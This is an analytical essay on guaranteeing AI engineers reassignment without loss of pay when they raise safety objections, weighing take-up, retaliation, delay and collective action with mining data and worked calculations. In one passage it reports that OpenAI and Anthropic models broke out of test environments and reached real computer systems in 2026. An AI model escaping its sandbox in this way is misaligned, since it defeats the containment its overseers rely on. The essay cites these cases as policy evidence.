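The outcomes of whistleblower complaints to the Department of Labor are a poor guide to how likely an employer is to honour a guarantee. People complain after something has gone wrong, so the outcomes leave out every employer that did what it had promised. They also leave out workers who were refused and gave up. Settlements are hard to classify, since a worker might have settled because she got everything she asked for or because she ran out of money.

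Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, a worker would have to give the Department of Labor up to 180 days to decide her complaint before she could take it to court. A training run could easily begin and end in that time.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

Anyone who claims retaliation also has to address the employer's motive. OpenAI, for example, dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI attributed her departure to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

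Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The timing fits her account, but an employer that had received a genuine complaint about an executive couldn't ignore it even if she had recently objected to a product. If every dismissal soon after an objection counted as retaliation, employees who expected to be dismissed could protect themselves by objecting to something.

A court would look for better evidence than timing. It might ask when the male employee complained, whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew of her objections, and how the company had treated other executives facing similar accusations. OpenAI would hold most of the answers, some of them in other people's personnel files, which a company has legitimate reasons to keep private.

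Both explanations could be partly true. Managers might have had a real complaint to deal with and also have been glad of a reason to lose a critic. Under a law like California's, the company could still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway, even if she was right about how her managers felt.

The executive's colleagues have to judge why she lost her job without seeing any of this evidence. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company learns from how hard it is to prove retaliation. They are campaigning for stronger protections, but their point holds even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer worried about a training run might stay quiet if she thinks there is an even chance that the executive lost her job for speaking up, and the company may be unable to reassure her without publishing confidential details.

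A right to reassignment wouldn't remove the fear of retaliation, since the company could still move an engineer and then dismiss her three months later, citing poor performance. Workers who know this will trust the right less than its wording suggests they should.

### Agreements that deter without being enforceable

Some employers discourage reports without retaliating against anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that broad confidentiality agreements deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

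A worker who believes she has signed away a legal right won't use it, which lowers take-up. Suppose an engineer's contract forbids her to discuss unreleased models with anyone outside the company. If the guarantee requires her to send evidence to an independent panel, she may assume that doing so would break her contract. A lawyer could probably tell her otherwise, but she would have to know there was a question to ask, find a lawyer, and describe the problem without, as she sees it, breaching the same clause.

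The SEC can enforce its rule against such agreements without waiting for a worker to come forward, because an official can read the contract. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year. But Sayidali and colleagues say companies keep writing such clauses because they still work. Presumably the risk of a fine is small compared with the benefit of keeping workers quiet.

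For a transfer guarantee, the easiest remedy would be to add a sentence to the confidentiality agreement stating that nothing in it prevents an employee from reporting a hazard or claiming a transfer, and naming the people she may tell. A notice on an internal web page would be less effective, because a worried employee will probably look first at the document she signed.

### A simple calculation

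The direct value of a guarantee can be written as a product of three quantities:

value per entitled worker = take-up × chance that the employer honours the right × loss avoided

The loss avoided is the amount that the worker would lose without the guarantee, minus anything that using it costs her, such as a missed promotion. For an AI engineer, suppose that it is $500,000 and that her employer honours the right 80% of the time. Both numbers are invented. Nobody knows the take-up of a right that doesn't exist yet, so the miners' 14.4% will have to stand in for it:

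0.144 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $57,600

An engineer who claims the transfer can expect much more than this: 80% of $500,000, or $400,000. The lower figure is the average over everyone entitled to the transfer, including the six in seven who don't claim it. A company that advertises its guarantee will naturally describe it from the claimant's point of view.

The other rows of the table change one quantity at a time, using two of the state figures from coal mining.

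| Case | Take-up | Chance honoured | Loss avoided | Value per entitled worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 14.4% | 80% | $500,000 | $57,600 |
| Take-up as in Virginia | 8.9% | 80% | $500,000 | $35,600 |
| Take-up as in Utah | 32.8% | 80% | $500,000 | $131,200 |
| Employer honours half of claims | 14.4% | 50% | $500,000 | $36,000 |
| Guarantee leaves out most of her shares | 14.4% | 80% | $150,000 | $17,280 |

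Miners in Virginia and Utah have the same federal right, but on these assumptions it would be worth almost four times as much per eligible worker in Utah as in Virginia. Take-up also has the most room to improve. Full employer compliance would raise the starting value only to $72,000, while doubling the miners' take-up would raise it to $115,200, even though most eligible people still wouldn't use the right.

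In practice the quantities affect each other. If a company refuses half of all claims, other workers hear about it and fewer of them claim. If take-up falls to 10% as a result, the value drops to $25,000 instead of the $36,000 in the table. Honouring claims likewise encourages more people to claim, so a company has good reason to honour its first few cases generously and, if the workers involved agree, to let others know.

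The average can also be misleading if the people who use the right differ from those who don't. Severely ill miners claimed more often than others. If the engineers with the most to lose are also the most likely to claim, the formula should use their loss rather than the average, and the guarantee is worth more. It is worth less if those engineers claim less often because they are the most afraid of upsetting their employer.

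The formula also leaves out workers who never become entitled, because it starts with those who are. If only three in ten engineers with a serious concern put it in writing, the starting value falls from $57,600 per entitled worker to about $17,000 per engineer with such a concern.

### What the calculation leaves out

A right can help people who never invoke it. Suppose the engineer tells her manager that she will file a report and ask for a transfer unless somebody closes the route from the training system to the internet. He doesn't want to lose her a week before the run, so he has it closed that afternoon. She stays and files no report, so the company records no use of the guarantee. By the formula, the guarantee was worth nothing to her, even though her threat to use it got the route closed.

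Low take-up can mean that a right is working, because an operator that cleans up its air to avoid having to move miners also reduces the number of claims. But that would be a generous explanation of the Part 90 figures. The right deters an operator only if it thinks miners might use it, and an operator that expects one sick miner in seven to claim has little to fear. The return of black lung in Central Appalachia also suggests that the transfer right has not put much pressure on mines there.

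Some workers may value the right as insurance. A miner with faint scarring might keep NIOSH's letter in case he is moved to a dustier section, and the occasional claim made many years after diagnosis suggests that a few miners do this. Under Part 90, he keeps the right while he waits, though he is still exposed to the dust. An engineer with a two-week deadline could not hold the right in reserve this way.

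Delay, which the formula leaves out, can also destroy the value of a right that a court eventually upholds. St. Joe had moved Simpson Butler more than nine years before the tribunal sent his case to a judge to calculate his back pay. Back pay can be paid late with interest, but a miner who spends those years in a dusty job can't undo the damage to his lungs.

How much delay matters to the engineer depends on what she wanted from the guarantee. Suppose the company refuses to move her, the run lasts four months, and a tribunal decides in her favour after ten. If she stayed on the run and kept her salary, the decision comes six months after the project ended, and no order can give her what she wanted, which was not to take part in it.

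If she refused to work and the company stopped paying her $300,000 salary, she would be $250,000 short by the time of the decision. Back pay would make up the sum, but only if she could live without it until then. A well-paid researcher with savings might manage, but a junior colleague who had just moved to San Francisco might not. Someone on a work visa could have to leave the country after 60 days if the company dismissed her. The same right, with the same chance of success, is therefore worth least to the people who can't wait for a decision.

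Moving the worker first and settling the dispute afterwards would preserve most of the guarantee's value. The company would sometimes move a person whose claim later failed, but it would lose fairly little because she would have kept working in the meantime. When a company wrongly refuses a move, it loses almost nothing, while the worker may lose everything the guarantee promised.

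## Whether moving objectors makes AI development safer

Moving a worker while a dispute continues protects the worker. The argument that it also protects the public depends on four premises:

1. Informed staff stay silent partly because they fear losing something.
2. A pay guarantee removes enough of that fear for more of them to speak.
3. The extra reports reach someone able to act on them.
4. The transfer doesn't itself make the project more dangerous.

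If one of these fails badly, the guarantee may still be fair to the worker, but it won't make AI safer. The evidence from AI companies, mostly from people who have resigned, concerns whether staff are afraid and what happens to their reports. The evidence on whether guaranteed pay overcomes fear comes mainly from coal mines and lead factories. Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI project becomes more dangerous after an objector leaves it, and the evidence from mining is of little help because the hazard there is mostly to the miner's own lungs.

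### Whether fear keeps staff silent

When Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October 2026, she told the BBC that people there were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that other current and former employees described similar fears to the BBC. Google replied that it has strict policies against retaliation.

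Past dismissals may contribute to the fear. HR NEWS reports that Google fired about 28 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices. A workers' group puts the eventual number fired at about 50. Mediafax's *Simțeam că trădez umanitatea*, relaying a report in The Guardian, says a DeepMind engineer in London has told an employment tribunal that the company dismissed him after he handed out leaflets about its military work. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, the article adds.

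But many AI staff do speak up. According to Financial Express' *Want future work to be pro-human*, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies and Anthropic's chief executive signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Robert O'Callahan, then an engineer at DeepMind, spent three weeks visiting its offices to talk to people about the threats from AI. He said publicly in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that he believed AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity, and he worked at the company for another ten months.

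Workers probably find it easier to say that AI in general is dangerous, especially when a chief executive agrees, than to say that their own manager's training run is badly isolated. The premise is most plausible for the second kind of statement, but evidence about such statements is also the scarcest, because these reports are usually confidential.

Some people may keep quiet because they think that their own work is harmless, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or that nobody would listen. Guaranteed pay would not encourage these people to speak up.

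### Whether guaranteed pay is enough

Only about one in seven eligible coal miners used the Part 90 option, even though it protected their pay. This is the best reason to doubt that money alone would persuade most frightened engineers. Liguori spoke of careers and of feeling watched, which a guarantee of salary and shares doesn't address.

Some AI workers have given up a lot of money with no guarantee of continued pay. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote about it, according to Free Press Journal's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*. Loss of pay therefore doesn't hold everyone back, but these cases are little evidence about colleagues who had the same worries but also had a mortgage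 and a work visa, and stayed.

O'Callahan's resignation in September 2026 is the closest known case to a failed transfer. He worked on tools for designing chips, and he told his team that he didn't think its goal, making AI much cheaper and faster, was good for people. Financial Express reports that he left because it was "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that wouldn't accelerate AI. He had also planned the date around a backpacking trip, and he said his departure had nothing to do with the other resignations that month. It is unclear whether he formally asked for a transfer. He seems to have had trouble finding a suitable post, so a promise to keep paying him would not have helped without a promise of such a post.

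### Whether reports reach someone able to act

Turner's case is a good test because his concerns reached almost the highest level they could. He had spent months trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied, and Google signed a few weeks later.

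This is one side of the story, and Google may have had reasons for rejecting the proposal that it didn't share with him. Its channels for raising concerns may be as safe as the company says, but concerns raised through them can still lead to no change.

A technical warning might be more likely to be acted on than a proposal to change a contract. If the engineer finds a route from the training system to the internet, a colleague can close it in an afternoon without giving up any revenue. Companies also sometimes stop work over such hazards. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. But they paused after the models had reached real computer systems, so this is weak evidence that they would act on an engineer's forecast.

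It therefore seems doubtful that moving workers who object to what a company sells makes AI development safer. The idea is more promising for workers who report faults that someone can check and fix. Any extra reports that a guarantee of reassignment without loss of pay prompts would help most if they were about such faults.

### Whether the transfer makes the project more dangerous

The most serious problem with the guarantee is that it may take the most careful people off the riskiest work. Their replacements will be people who were willing to take the job, so they will tend to be less worried about it.

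A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose five engineers work on a training run that contains a flaw nobody has noticed. Two of them are worried and look hard, so each has a 30% chance of finding it. The other three have a 10% chance each. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (0.7² × 0.9³) = 64%

Now suppose the two worried engineers report a different problem and transfer, and the company replaces them with people like the other three:

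1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

To make up for the loss, a review prompted by the objectors' reports would have to catch about 40% of the flaws that the new team misses. A good review might do that, but a reviewer who looks only at the reported problem could easily miss the other flaws.

The calculation assumes that the two engineers would otherwise have stayed and kept looking, but many people in their position would leave. Gizmodo reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, stepped down. Several other safety researchers have left Anthropic and DeepMind without any transfer guarantee. If an engineer would have resigned anyway, the project loses her either way, and a transfer at least keeps her knowledge inside the company. If ten people use the guarantee and seven of them would otherwise have quit, the project has lost only three careful people because of it.

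An objector who stays in the job may not give it her full attention. Turner wrote that when Google signed the Pentagon contract, he "just couldn't do any more work". Some Google staff have threatened to keep quietly avoiding work that would improve the company's AI, according to SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*. An engineer who has secretly stopped trying may be more dangerous than a vacant post, because her colleagues think somebody is checking the network.

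How seriously a replacement takes safety concerns also depends on the job. Someone who applies to replace a safety tester has probably chosen safety work and may be as careful as the worker who was moved. On a team whose job is to finish a training run on time, a replacement is more likely to see the original objection as a nuisance.

#### The argument for staying involved

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business during the 2018 dispute over military AI, has made a version of this objection about whole companies. In a passage that SAN quotes, she wrote that refusing to engage "doesn't change the outcome" but "removes you from it". The dispute was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google dropped it after staff protests, and the defence contractor Palantir took over. Greene argues that later contractors expanded the programme to include the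 offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly argued that withdrawing from military work would reduce the company's chance to influence how people use the technology. That argument is hard to reconcile with his offer to let objectors look for other work inside Microsoft. By the same reasoning, employees who moved off military projects would lose influence over them, leaving the projects to the staff with the fewest doubts.

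Greene has a record to defend, and people dispute her account. She describes Google's part in Maven as landmine detection, disaster recovery and identifying objects, whereas *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the footage analysis as part of targeting. Even if Greene is right about what Palantir did later, the Pentagon might have asked Google for the same things. Google's return to military work hasn't given it much control. Its 2026 contract says the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful uses.

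Her argument is stronger for the engineer than for Google, because an engineer on a training run can change the network settings herself and loses that ability if she leaves.

#### When an objection becomes a vacancy

A manager who receives a safety report normally has to fix the problem or explain why it isn't one. A right to transfer gives the manager a third option, which is to replace the person who reported it. The engineer who reports the faulty isolation could join another team within days, a new engineer could take over on the run, and human resources could mark the case "resolved". The company would then have honoured the guarantee in full, even though no one had looked at the network.

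Three additions to the guarantee would reduce this risk, though each has limits.

A rule could require the company to review the concern whether or not the worker moves, as in the holding-period design, so that a transfer alone could not close the case. The deadline for the review should depend on when the run starts. If the reviewer needs longer, the company should delay the step that worries the worker or have a senior executive sign a decision to go ahead before the review is finished.

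The successor could have a right to read the report before accepting the post. Canadian rules on refusing dangerous work already require employers to tell a replacement about the first refusal. A successor who knows about the suspected route to the internet is much more likely to check it, even if he isn't a worrier. He should also have the same right to object. But showing him the report would make it hard to keep the engineer's identity secret, and a new recruit who wants to impress his manager may read it and sign anyway.

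The engineer could also keep a right to be heard. She could see the reviewer's answer and the test results about the hazard she reported, and speak at the meeting that decides whether the run goes ahead. This would preserve some of the influence that Greene thinks people lose by leaving, but it would fade as the project changed and her knowledge went out of date. The company might also restrict her access to protect confidential information, and being heard may achieve nothing, as Turner found.

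Together, these additions would probably answer the complaint that a transfer buries the objection. But they would only partly replace a careful person who was there every day, and a reviewer would still need the power to delay the run.

### Authority to stop work

Some industries give every worker authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. A supervisor then examines the hazard, and work resumes once it has been dealt with. This is a better safety measure for the engineer's specific worry than a transfer, because it pauses the run and keeps her on the team.

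It also costs far more. If a run uses 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour (both figures are invented), each idle day costs $2.4 million, more than twice the yearly pay of the engineer in the earlier example. A company would presumably want limits. For example, any engineer could stop a run for 24 hours, but a second person would have to agree to extend the stop. It is unclear whether any frontier developer gives ordinary engineers this power. Companies did pause some of their most advanced work in the summer of 2026, but their leaders ordered those pauses.

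Letting a worker stop a project works well when the concern is a fault that someone can find and repair. If the concern is a moral objection, one person with a settled conviction could stop the project forever. A worker may also find it harder to halt the work of forty colleagues the week before a deadline than to leave the project quietly, so some people who would never stop the work would take a transfer.

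The engineer could use the two rights in sequence. She stops the run for a day, a reviewer examines the network's isolation and finds it adequate, and the run restarts. If she still disagrees, she transfers. Her departure is then less dangerous than it would have been the day before, because the reviewer has checked the network.

### Resigning instead

Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023, had already tried staying. She helped to organise a demonstration outside its London office in February 2026 and remained at the company until 20 October. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* quotes her farewell letter in Italian. She wrote that she could no longer enter the office without an oppressive sense of disgust, and that no job was worth it if staying meant denying who she was. She has also said that attention to "rogue" models distracts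 from decisions that company leaders are making now.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic building the base models that later products depend on. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Fortune reported.

No other post at DeepMind would have satisfied Liguori. Coxon probably wouldn't have accepted a different post at Anthropic, because he objected to a race that the company couldn't end alone. A transfer might have kept them at their companies, where they could still raise concerns with colleagues, but only if they had wanted to stay.

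Resigning also let them reach people they would not have reached through an internal report or a quiet move to another team. After Coxon's posts, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who shared his concerns, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. It is too early to say whether this will make AI safer.

Coxon could also tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. A transferred engineer whose guarantee protects her shares can't say that. The better the guarantee protects her money, the more reason she has to want the company to prosper, so outsiders may discount what she says about its safety. This is a drawback, but I think it is smaller than it looks, because her report goes first to people inside the company who can check it.

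### Project Maven and the protests of 2026

In 2018 Google staff changed the company's policy by acting together. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

Later protests achieved less. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter against military contracts, TIME reported. Google took no decisive action on it, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. In February 2025 the company dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google to reject the Pentagon contract, and the company signed it within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The employees' request later gathered about 1,000 signatures.

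Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave the magazine several reasons for the change. She said layoffs had weakened staff and Google had closed many of the mailing lists they used to organise. Competitors had accepted similar Pentagon terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused. Many staff also didn't know about the contract, because Google never announced it internally.

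Two protests eight years apart can't show which of these mattered most, and the 2018 petition was also several times larger. Both protests concerned military customers, so they are evidence about how much influence staff have, not about whether protests make training runs safer.

A transfer guarantee could weaken collective action by letting unhappy employees leave a project individually. Google might have found it easier to ignore the Maven petition if the people who resigned had moved quietly to other teams instead. But the guarantee could also make people bolder, since someone who can count on another post has less to lose by signing a petition. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

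### A conditional pledge

Researchers may hesitate to act because one person's absence changes little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to address this. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier company made the same promise. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the company, and keep the signers' names secret unless the pledge took effect. The paper suggests that the pledge cover seven developers, including two in China.

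This is still a proposal, with no settled numbers. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety projects, which is close to reassignment. The proposal lists lost income, dismissal and visa problems among the likely barriers, but it doesn't include a pay guarantee.

A guarantee would reduce the financial risk to an individual of signing the pledge. Without one, the engineer who earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares a year would lose $250,000 if the pledge took effect for three months. If she also had a 20% chance of dismissal, which would cost her another $1 million, her expected loss would be $450,000. With a guaranteed post on a safety project, she would keep her pay, and if her chance of dismissal fell to 5%, her expected loss would be $50,000. (The odds and the cost of dismissal are invented.) She could then reasonably sign with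 much less confidence that the pledge would do any good.

The guarantee would have to cover a coordinated refusal, though, and most designs for individual transfers don't clearly do that. A company that could find a new post for one engineer might not have posts for 300, and would probably call their refusal a strike.

According to the proposal, the pledge should impress governments more than an open letter does because signers accept a personal sacrifice. With guaranteed pay, more people might sign, but each signature would be weaker evidence of how worried the signer is.

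The pledge takes effect only if every company reaches the minimum, so a guarantee at one company wouldn't be enough. The result depends on the company where staff are most reluctant to sign, which may well be the one that protects them least.
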